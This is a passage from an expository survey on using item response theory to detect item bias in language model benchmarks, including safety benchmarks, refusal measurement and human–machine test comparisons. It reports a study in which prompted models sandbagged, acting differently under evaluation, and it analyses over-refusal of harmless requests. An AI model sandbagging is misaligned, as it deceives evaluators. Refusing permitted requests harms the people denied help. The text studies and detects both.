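The labelers saw the text of each question but not the correct answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found that the correct answer can matter a great deal. They analyzed 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BBH with a statistical model that gives every model and item a position on a map:

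log odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness − distance between model and item

Items end up close together when the same models do better on them than expected. Within many tasks, items with the same correct answer formed clusters. One task, Web of Lies, asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. BgGPT got all 122 items right where the answer was yes, and none of the 128 where it was no. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their scores on the task were nearly the same, at 49% and 51%. A third model got more than 90% of both kinds right.

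If the models in one family lean toward "yes" more than those in another, every item whose correct answer is "yes" will appear to favor the first family, whatever the question is about. Luo and colleagues didn't sort their models by family, so this is only a candidate explanation for the DIF that Zheng and Yang found on BBH. A safety benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless requests has the same structure, because a model that refuses everything passes every harmful item and fails every harmless one.

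Part of the clustering came from how the evaluation scored answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only whether they scored each option by the probability of its letter or of its full text. Items clustered by answer more strongly with letter scoring.

Correcting for such tendencies can change a model's rank by hundreds of places. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers on BBH, and ranked 396th and 344th by a score that included their answer tendencies. Without that component, they ranked 814th and 97th. The second ranking is not necessarily the true one. In the smaller experiment, a similar correction lowered the letter-based ranking's correlation with the text-based ranking, which doesn't depend on letters, from 0.98 to 0.88 (for 17 of the models).

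Wrong answer keys are another cause that a description of the question's content would miss. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for them in seven benchmarks, using responses from 114 models. They fitted two curves to each item. In one, the chance of matching the key rises toward 100% as models get stronger. In the other, it falls toward zero because stronger models more often choose the right answer, which the key marks wrong. They then took the 200 items with the strongest evidence for the falling curve and set aside questions with no single best answer. GPT-5.4, after weighing the verdicts of several strong models, judged that 95% of the rest had a wrong key. In one of these, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better included the claim that women should take the lead in meetings.

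An error in the answer key can look like differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose the right answer to an item is A but the key says B. Models in a strong family choose A 90% of the time and B otherwise, so they get credit 10% of the time. Models in a weaker family choose A 60% of the time and B otherwise, so they get credit 40% of the time. A DIF method that assumes the chance of credit rises with ability predicts that the stronger family will do better, so it will report a large bias against that family. A method that compares models within ability strata would not flag the item, provided that mistakes depend only on ability. On a safety test, a harmless prompt mislabeled as harmful would have the same effect, and the models with the best judgment would fail it most often.

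A model's agreement with wrong answer keys doesn't always depend only on its ability. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score responses by how much people would like them) that agreed with 78% of the detected wrong keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them. If a whole model family shared such data, the wrong keys would raise its scores relative to equally able models from other families.

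Models from the same developer can also share weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, contains grammar items chosen because a panel of models, one from each of five developers, had got them wrong. For each developer, the analysis rescored every model on the leaderboard using only the items that at least two of the other four panel models had got wrong. Compared with the rest of the leaderboard, Meta's models gained 0.12 on an accuracy measure that runs from −1 to 1, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. The effect persisted when the panel models were excluded, which suggests that a model is more likely to get an item wrong if another model from the same developer does.

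### What "architecture" means in leaderboard data

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, seem to measure architecture directly. They analyzed over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran models on six benchmarks. They split the variation in scores among four sources and their combinations. A second version also accounted for each model's size.

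| Source of variation | Share of variance | Share when the analysis includes size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Deployment, such as chat tuning or compression | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Architecture combined with benchmark | 2.9% | 3.7% |

Hardy and colleagues define architecture as the base architecture together with the model generation, which separates one release of a model line from the next. In the coarsest of their three groupings, the 54 categories are what they call the LLM "family". The 4.2% therefore mostly describes differences between lines of left-to-right transformers. It doesn't estimate the effect of switching to denoising or to a state-space model, so it isn't evidence that such an effect would be small, or smaller than the effect of who submitted the model.

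"Contributor" combines the Hugging Face account with whether the model and its base model are still available. Hardy and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for factors the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data, tuning methods and computing budgets. The estimate for contributor was higher than the one for architecture in all three groupings, but both are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 3% to 13% for contributor and 2% to 10% for architecture.

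Neither share measures DIF. The 4.2% reflects how far apart the groups are on average, which could be impact or a bias common to all the tests. The last row of the table comes closest to DIF because it reflects a group doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others, but it compares whole benchmarks rather than items.

In the same study, Hardy and colleagues estimated one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. Models that used a chat template, a standard format for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Only the IFEval estimate was very stable when they changed the sample of items. If the diffusion models in a comparison had more instruction tuning than the transformers, items that require following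 instructions closely would favor the diffusion models, and the analyst could easily mistake the effect of tuning for an effect of architecture.

### Translated tests as a contrast

A study of translations avoids some of these problems because the same models answer every version of the test, so differences between versions can't come from one group having better training data or a different owner. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* covers 102 models and 11 languages, and estimates item parameters separately for each language. It found DIF on about half the items of the mathematics test MGSM, and also examined which properties of an item carry over from one language to another.

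The order of the items by difficulty carried over fairly well across the languages, with a Kendall's W of 0.54 (1 means identical rankings). For discrimination, W was only 0.19, and unrelated rankings of 11 languages would average about 0.09. These values correspond to correlations between pairs of languages of about 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. The difficulty figure comes from a statistical model without discrimination, but the two-parameter model gives almost the same value, 0.53. Within a language, estimates from separate halves of the model pool agreed strongly, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason that discrimination carried over less well than difficulty.

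Item difficulty carries over even though half the items show DIF, because the items' difficulties are spread out. If one item has a difficulty of −2 and another of 2, the second can become a full unit easier in translation and still be the harder of the two. A shift like this keeps the items in the same order, but average scores may no longer be comparable.

Discrimination matters most when shortening a test, since the usual method keeps the items that separate models most sharply. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the researchers picked half the items using results in one language and checked how well those items ranked new models in another. The correlation with the full test was 0.88 using difficulty alone and 0.78 using the two-parameter model. Most of that loss came from the two-parameter model's difficulty estimates, which transferred less well, and a smaller part came from discrimination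 itself. There was no loss on MGSM.

This result may not carry over to architectures, because the study changed the language of the items and kept the models the same, while a comparison of architectures changes the models and keeps the items. But if discrimination is also the less stable property across architectures, a short safety test made of the items that best separate transformers might rank transformers accurately and diffusion models inaccurately. Given enough diffusion models, an analyst could check this by estimating discrimination separately for each architecture.

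### From families to architectures

We can't estimate the effect of architecture from family data, but the data show a problem with the simplest study, which compares one diffusion family with one transformer family. That study would probably find DIF even if denoising had no effect on any item, because DIF also appears between two transformer families.

In the worked example, the phishing item's odds ratio of 3 is a gap of 1.10 in log odds between transformers and diffusion models. Suppose that families with the same architecture vary on such an item with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds (an invented figure), and that the analyst has tested each family thoroughly enough to remove all other uncertainty.

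| Transformer families | Diffusion families | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.32 | 3.5 |

The gap is unremarkable with only one family of each kind, even though it would be highly significant in an ordinary DIF test that treated 240 models as independent.

Zheng and Yang's comparison of pairs within and between families suggests a design for such a study. An analyst could measure how often close pairs change order when both models are transformers from different families, and how often they do when one is a transformer and the other a diffusion model. Only the amount by which the second rate exceeds the first would point to architecture, provided that the diffusion families come from different developers.

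All the models would also need to be tested with the same evaluation software. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one program and 48.8 with another. They also note that published evaluations rarely include results for individual items, so an analyst comparing architectures will probably have to rerun most of the models.

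## Response data from safety benchmarks

In 2026, several teams collected enough responses to safety benchmarks to fit item response models. Their results show which behaviors a safety score combines, which an analyst needs to know before using such a score to match transformers with diffusion models.

### Eight benchmarks and at least two traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 chat models. They discarded responses that the judges failed to score, along with items that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255 items. For their trait analysis, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every remaining item.

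They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, so each AI model got eight estimates of θ. They then used factor analysis to see whether fewer traits (factors) could account for the correlations among the eight estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance between AI models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor solution, with a CFI of 0.97, reached the conventional threshold of 0.95.

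| Trait | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score, a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program that looks for phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests, and the trait estimates from the two have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes an item by answering it. Its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

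The third trait, "contextual harm", is the least certain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted statistical models with several traits directly to the items, adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for held-out models, and adding a third improved them less than half as much. They treat "at least two" traits as the robust conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks judged by a program that looks for phrases, so "contextual harm" might partly be a tendency to word refusals in a way the program recognizes. If so, a diffusion model with an unusual style could score low on this trait even if it refused as often as other models.

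The trait names are also only summaries. Do-Not-Answer is a set of requests a model should refuse, yet it groups with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they have not validated the three traits as real properties of models.

### Why one safety total is a poor matching score

Matching on a total went wrong in the earlier example that mixed caution with reading skill. It can also go wrong when a single trait raises the score on some items and lowers it on others, as strictness does on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Here is an invented comparison:

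| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Diffusion models | 90% | 50% | 70% |

With transformers as the reference group, Δ is about +3.2 for every harmful request and −2.0 for every harmless one, even though the diffusion models differ from the transformers only in being stricter.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much ordinary total scores mix these behaviors. The average correlation between pairs of the eight benchmarks was only 0.10. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard it was −0.18, but it rose to 0.78 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. After the reversal, a 25-item test reproduced the ranking on the combined score with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The reversed total would be a reasonable matching score for a DIF test of refusal items, but a poor safety score, because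 a model that refused every request would rank first.

HarmBench by itself also measures more than one behavior. Stewart and colleagues estimated separate traits for its direct requests, its requests within longer scenarios and its copyright items. The direct-request and scenario traits had a correlation of 0.79, while the copyright trait had correlations of 0.45 and 0.60 with them. After the team removed the copyright items, separate traits for direct requests and scenarios still predicted held-out responses slightly better than a single trait.

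Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and 13 of 398 items showed DIF when they matched the models on a single trait. When they matched models separately within each type of item, only one item still showed DIF. This is the best available evidence that matching on a single total can create apparent DIF on a safety benchmark, but it doesn't show that the developers' models respond alike. As the researchers point out, the separate trait estimates come from the same items as the DIF tests and can absorb real differences between developers.

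The drop from 13 flagged items to one came from a cutoff made strict to account for testing many items. The drop is proportionally smaller with an ordinary 5% threshold for each item, where 94 items differed under the single trait and 50 under the separate traits. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some developer effect may remain, or the excess may come from treating 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models as independent.

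Models with the same trait estimates can still respond very differently. In 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 134 models, a 40-item test couldn't separate the two models on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the typical model changed its score on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer and 25% in TruthfulQA when the team ran it again. It is therefore unremarkable for one diffusion model and one transformer to disagree on many items.

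### Safety scores and capability

A model's total score on a safety benchmark can also depend on its general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

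A correlation of this kind has several possible causes. More capable models may interpret prompts more accurately and so make fewer mistakes on a test of judgment, which would mean that the score partly measures capability. Developers that can afford more computing may also do more safety training, in which case the larger models really are safer.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) later analyzed responses from 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 individual questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Without any information about what each benchmark was for, the analysis found two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety. The table gives the absolute value of each benchmark's correlation with each dimension, because the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary.

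| Benchmark | What it contains | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful prompts, 250 harmless ones | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful and harmless requests in about equal numbers | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Questions that invite social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Questions that test for dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

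The 2024 finding therefore fits BBQ and WMDP well and the refusal benchmarks poorly. BBQ items can be hard to follow. One describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model that confuses the two may give the stereotyped answer by mistake. On WMDP, models with better reasoning score lower, because a response counts as safe if it doesn't supply the dangerous knowledge.

In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts follow the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless prompts follow reasoning. This seems to conflict with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found that scores on harmless requests fall as refusal strictness rises. But none of their eight benchmarks tests reasoning, so their analysis had no reasoning trait that could account for failures of comprehension. Answering a harmless request that looks harmful probably requires both a willingness to answer and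 enough understanding to see that the request is harmless.

Differences in capability are a particular problem when comparing architectures, because new designs are often less capable. DiffusionGemma scored 9 points lower than Gemma 4 on graduate-level science questions. If a diffusion model had a similar deficit in the skills that BBQ and WMDP require, it would look more prejudiced on BBQ and safer on WMDP, even if its safety training had worked equally well. The BBQ result would be a misleading measure of prejudice, but the WMDP result might reflect a real safety advantage, since a model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have.

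All 100 models came out by March 2025. Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The correlations also describe the models as a group, so they don't show how much reasoning ability affects the safety scores of any one architecture.

### Is more refusal always safer?

On a benchmark of harmful requests, a model can raise its score by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates good judgment from a general readiness to say yes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals with two measures:

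d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A lower c means that it is more willing to refuse in general. Here are two invented models:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
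|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |

Model B scores 7 points higher on a test of harmful requests but is no better at recognizing them. An 8-point gap between a transformer and a diffusion model could likewise arise without either model being better at recognizing harmful requests.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's request. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusing-first prompts. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. Models differed greatly on both measures, though the three most capable answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

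Reporting d′ and c separately would make comparisons between architectures more informative but wouldn't remove the need for a DIF test. If the wording of the safe requests confuses diffusion models, their d′ will fall for a reason that may have little to do with how well they recognize harm.

Whether Model A or Model B is safer depends on the requests they will get. Model B's extra refusals may be worthwhile if most of the unsafe requests concern weapons, but they may do harm if the safe requests come from people asking how to treat an overdose.

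Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a statistical model for tendencies of which a system can have too much as well as too little. They call such tendencies propensities. Each item has an ideal band, from l to u, and the probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first σ term is small if θ is below the band and the second is small if it is above. The factor A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also increase a for narrow bands, so that the probability stays close to one half at the edges.

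Let θ be the tendency to refuse, and take a parent's question about how much of a medicine would be dangerous for a toddler. A model that is too compliant might give details that help someone cause harm, and a model that is too strict would withhold urgent advice. If the band runs from −1 to 1 and the starting value of a is 1, the probabilities are:

| θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
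| Chance of a good response | 7% | 57% | 100% | 57% | 7% |

A system cannot be too strict in response to a blunt request for a weapon, so the upper limit u is infinite and the equation reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model. A benchmark made up entirely of such requests can use the ordinary model. On a benchmark with many items like the toddler question, the ordinary model would give very strict and very lax systems the same low θ, so a DIF test would match them with each other.

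No one seems to have fitted the band model to refusals yet. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four other propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push models toward one extreme or the other, and the estimated propensity usually moved as intended.

The evidence that propensities help predict behavior is modest. On six existing benchmarks, the team predicted which items each model would get right, first from the items' demands on capabilities alone and then from their demands on propensities as well. Adding propensities raised accuracy by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for benchmarks left out when fitting the predictor. Accuracy did not reliably improve when the predictor was fitted on other items from the same benchmarks.

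GPT-4.1 set the band for each item by reading it and following written guidelines, so the team didn't need responses from a large pool of models to estimate item parameters. This could be especially useful for rare architectures, because a researcher could estimate the propensity of a single diffusion model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities with ready-made guidelines and items for this kind of work. The researcher would still be assuming invariance, meaning that the bands are right for a diffusion model too.

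### Short tests and the models behind them

Much of the interest in item response theory for safety comes from its potential to save money. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used adaptive testing on six benchmarks. An adaptive test works like this:

1. Start by assuming that the model has an average θ.
2. Give it the item that provides the most information at that θ, as measured by a²P(1 − P).
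3. Update θ from the response.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set length.

On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full benchmark's. On HarmBench, random items worked about as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough to reach a correlation of 0.90, but 3,000 adaptively chosen items were not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several benchmarks, but that their advantage over random items mostly disappeared by 50 items.

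Spagliardi and colleagues also found that estimates of θ could separate models with nearly perfect scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 conversations written by people trying to provoke harmful responses, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates rest on very little evidence, because a model that scores 0.999 has failed only one item. If that item works differently for diffusion models, the ranking of the safest models could change.

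These checks all used models from the same pool. Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models at random, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and tested the short versions on the ten. Most of the models set aside had close relatives among the rest, so the results are weak evidence of how well the short versions would work on a new design. Spagliardi and colleagues write that the parameters are specific to the models they evaluated, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need their own calibration.

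Neither paper reports a test of invariance across groups, even in its appendices. In their appendices, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare statistical models and numbers of traits, and Spagliardi and colleagues check how well the equation fits each benchmark. Ai2's account of *BenchMIRT* doesn't report an invariance test either. Such a test could estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination separately for two architectures, or calibrate the items on transformers and then predict the responses of a different design.

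The data for such an analysis don't exist yet for diffusion models. A first attempt with hybrid models would be possible, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their data on 192 models, including two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 hybrids. Two models are far too few for a DIF test, but a different kind of check works on one model at a time.

### Person-fit: checking a single model

A person-fit statistic measures how plausible one test-taker's pattern of answers is, given the item parameters and the test-taker's θ. Examiners use it to look for cheating or careless answering. For example, a student who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones has a suspicious pattern, even if their total score is ordinary.

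Take four safety items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The first two are blunt harmful requests and the last two hide the harm inside a story. Two invented models each pass two items, which gives both an estimated θ of 0:

| | Blunt 1 | Blunt 2 | Story 1 | Story 2 | Probability of this pattern | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing at θ = 0 | 95% | 82% | 18% | 5% | | |
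| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 61% | 0.7 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.007% | −6.7 |

The last column gives l_z, the statistic Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. To calculate it, an analyst takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected for a model with that θ, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means the scale describes the model badly. Model D refuses the disguised requests and complies with the blunt ones, so its score of 50% doesn't mean the same thing as Model C's.

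Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on sandbagging, which means deliberately behaving differently during a test. They used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase. They set the cutoff for l_z at −0.87, which flags 10% of ordinary models.

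| Where the instruction applied | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest category only | 31 | 90% |
| Prompts with the trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |
| Every item | 31 | 35% |

An architecture that has trouble with one kind of prompt, such as templates with blanks, would resemble the runs in which only one category changed. A researcher with a single diffusion model could calculate l_z from item parameters that come mostly from transformers. A very low value would be a warning that the model's total isn't comparable with the transformers' totals. The researcher could then check which items produced the most surprising responses. The detection rates are probably too optimistic for this purpose, because an instruction to be as cautious as possible is likely to change responses more than a side effect of denoising would.

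A flag also has other possible causes. By design, one ordinary model in ten is flagged, so a single flagged diffusion model proves little. Two unrelated diffusion models would both be flagged by chance only about one time in a hundred. Unusual training data could also cause a flag, as could a benchmark that mixes traits such as refusal and memorization of copyrighted text.

Person-fit misses most changes that affect every item by a similar amount, because the responses look like those of an ordinary model with a different θ. In the runs where the instruction applied to every item, the typical estimate of θ rose by 1.69, but the response pattern often stayed plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of these runs by comparing the new θ with an earlier estimate for the same model, but a new architecture has no trustworthy earlier estimate.

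## Comparisons of humans and machines on the same test

People and computer programs differ more in how they work than any two language models do. Researchers have long given people and programs the same tests, and some have checked directly whether a test works the same way for both. Most of these tests cover intelligence, personality or school subjects rather than safety, but the measurement problem is the same.

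### A test for any agent

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an intelligence test for any agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine. The test should favor no kind of system, rest on precise mathematical definitions, and work at any level of ability and any speed. Ordinary IQ tests don't meet these requirements because they rely on skills and knowledge typical of human adults. They are also easy to game. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored fairly well on many of them. When the psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested giving IQ tests to machines, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

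In their own test, the agent acts in a series of small artificial worlds and receives rewards, so no one has to explain the task in words. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. Each world had three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, with Good leaving rewards and Evil leaving penalties. The player had to work out which was which and stay close to Good. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random would average 0.

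Twenty university researchers, teachers and PhD students each played seven worlds. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which action yields the most reward in each situation, played the same seven. The people saw colored squares and neutral symbols, while the algorithm received a description of what each cell contained.

The algorithm averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.506). With so few players, the results are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for the algorithm to a lead of about 0.05 for the people. The large human lead one might expect is therefore unlikely, though the results don't prove a tie.

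Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took this as a problem with the test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the scores failed to reflect the real difference. They could not have learned this from the scores alone and had to rely on what they already knew about the algorithm. A safety team testing a new architecture has no such knowledge to check a surprising score against.

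The researchers suspected that the main problem was the selection of worlds. The method for generating them favored very simple patterns, Good and Evil ignored what the player did, and little that a player learned in one world was useful in the next. The comparison was also flawed because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find the best for Q-learning, and because the people, unlike the algorithm, could not start each world with a blank memory.

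Rewards fell as the patterns in a world became more complex, with a correlation of −0.44 for the algorithm and −0.26 for the people. Complexity may have made a world harder for the algorithm than for people, which would be a form of DIF. But the people differed more from one another, which alone would weaken their correlation.

Two years later, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) that the prototype could still count as universal but did not measure intelligence properly. In their view, a universal test keeps the task the same for everyone and adapts only the interface, which must not add or hide information. Many interfaces meet this condition, and they can produce different scores. People would score much lower if they saw one of these worlds as a string of characters instead of a picture, although the information is identical. For language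 models, the prompt format is part of the interface, and the best format for a transformer may not be the best for a diffusion model.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor hand control hides what they know. The distinction can also help confirm a real difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words but not the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract wasn't the main obstacle.

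Firestone draws three conditions for a fair comparison from research on image recognition:

1. Give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes that still fooled them also made people see a dog, at least when the picture appeared only briefly.
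2. Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
3. Fit the task to each system. As researchers cropped a picture more and more tightly, people's accuracy suddenly collapsed at a certain size, while that of the networks declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. When another team chose crops by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

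Nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. Firestone could not attribute this difference between people and networks to human limits, the available labels or a poorly matched task. The networks date from 2018, so only Firestone's reasoning applies to current systems, not the result itself.

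The first two conditions are fairly easy to apply to language models. A tester can give both architectures the same length limit and the same chance to reason before the scored answer. In the example about mixing cleaning products, the tester would score the whole response instead of the first word.

The third is harder to reconcile with measurement invariance, because if each architecture gets its own items, there may be no shared items for placing both on one scale.

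Safety tests should also sometimes measure what a model does rather than what it is capable of. A model that can recognize a dangerous request but complies with it anyway is unsafe. Removing a limit from the test makes sense only if the limit will also be absent when people use the model.

### Human personality tests on language models

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues directly tested invariance between people and models. They used questionnaires for the "Big Five", a widely used theory of personality with five traits, such as extraversion. Respondents rate statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the analyst reverses their scores by subtracting them from 6.

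Suppose a model answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". After the second item is reverse-scored, its scores are 4 and 2. They average 3, which looks like the score of an ordinary person in the middle of the scale. The 2-point gap between the two kinds of item shows that the model tends to agree regardless of what the item says. In a sample of 1,015,342 people, the average gap was close to zero. It was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.6 for GPT-4, a larger gap than 89% of people had, but not a statistically unusual one.

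Sühr and colleagues then had the models fill in a 60-item questionnaire 100 times, each time in the role of a different persona. When people fill it in, the items fall into five groups, one for each trait, and answers within a group vary together. None of the three models produced this pattern, with or without personas.

Some of the same researchers give an example in a later paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026). The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Unequal loadings like these violate metric invariance. Squaring them shows that the trait explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's.

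The weak point is the choice of respondents. The human loading came from 470 different people, and the model's came from 100 runs of one model. Five traits might describe how people differ from each other without describing how one person's answers vary from day to day. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer to them. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that standard validation methods rely on differences between individuals, and that it is still unclear whether a model should count as an individual or a population. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. Their results are a good reason not to read a model's score as if it were a person's, but they are little evidence of how well a test compares one model with another.

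Other evidence is more favorable to the human questionnaires. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger signs of the expected structure in the answers of larger models and of instruction-trained models. But it too suggests developing personality tests specifically for language models.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Sühr and colleagues (2026) argue for tests designed specifically for AI. Developers calibrate a human test on a defined group, such as English-speaking adults, and its scores lose their meaning outside that group. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may not describe language models, while models may differ in ways that have no human equivalent. AI testers also have advantages over psychologists because they can change the order of the answers and see the effect on the same model, or train several models on similar material before testing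 them.

Tests written for AI can still favor one kind of model. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law could raise a model's average without making it more generally intelligent. They conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance even between language models.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) built a questionnaire of this kind, with 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, including hybrids of transformers and state-space models. Factor analysis of the answers to the 240 ordinary rating items, rather than a theory, produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

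Neither factor model fit the data well. A strict model, in which each item reflects only one trait, had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.528, far below the conventional threshold of 0.95. A looser model, which lets items reflect several traits, reached only 0.646. Factor models of broad personality questionnaires often fit human answers badly too. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports fit indices of 0.81 and 0.75 for human answers to a Big Five questionnaire, which is still a much better fit than Contreras found.

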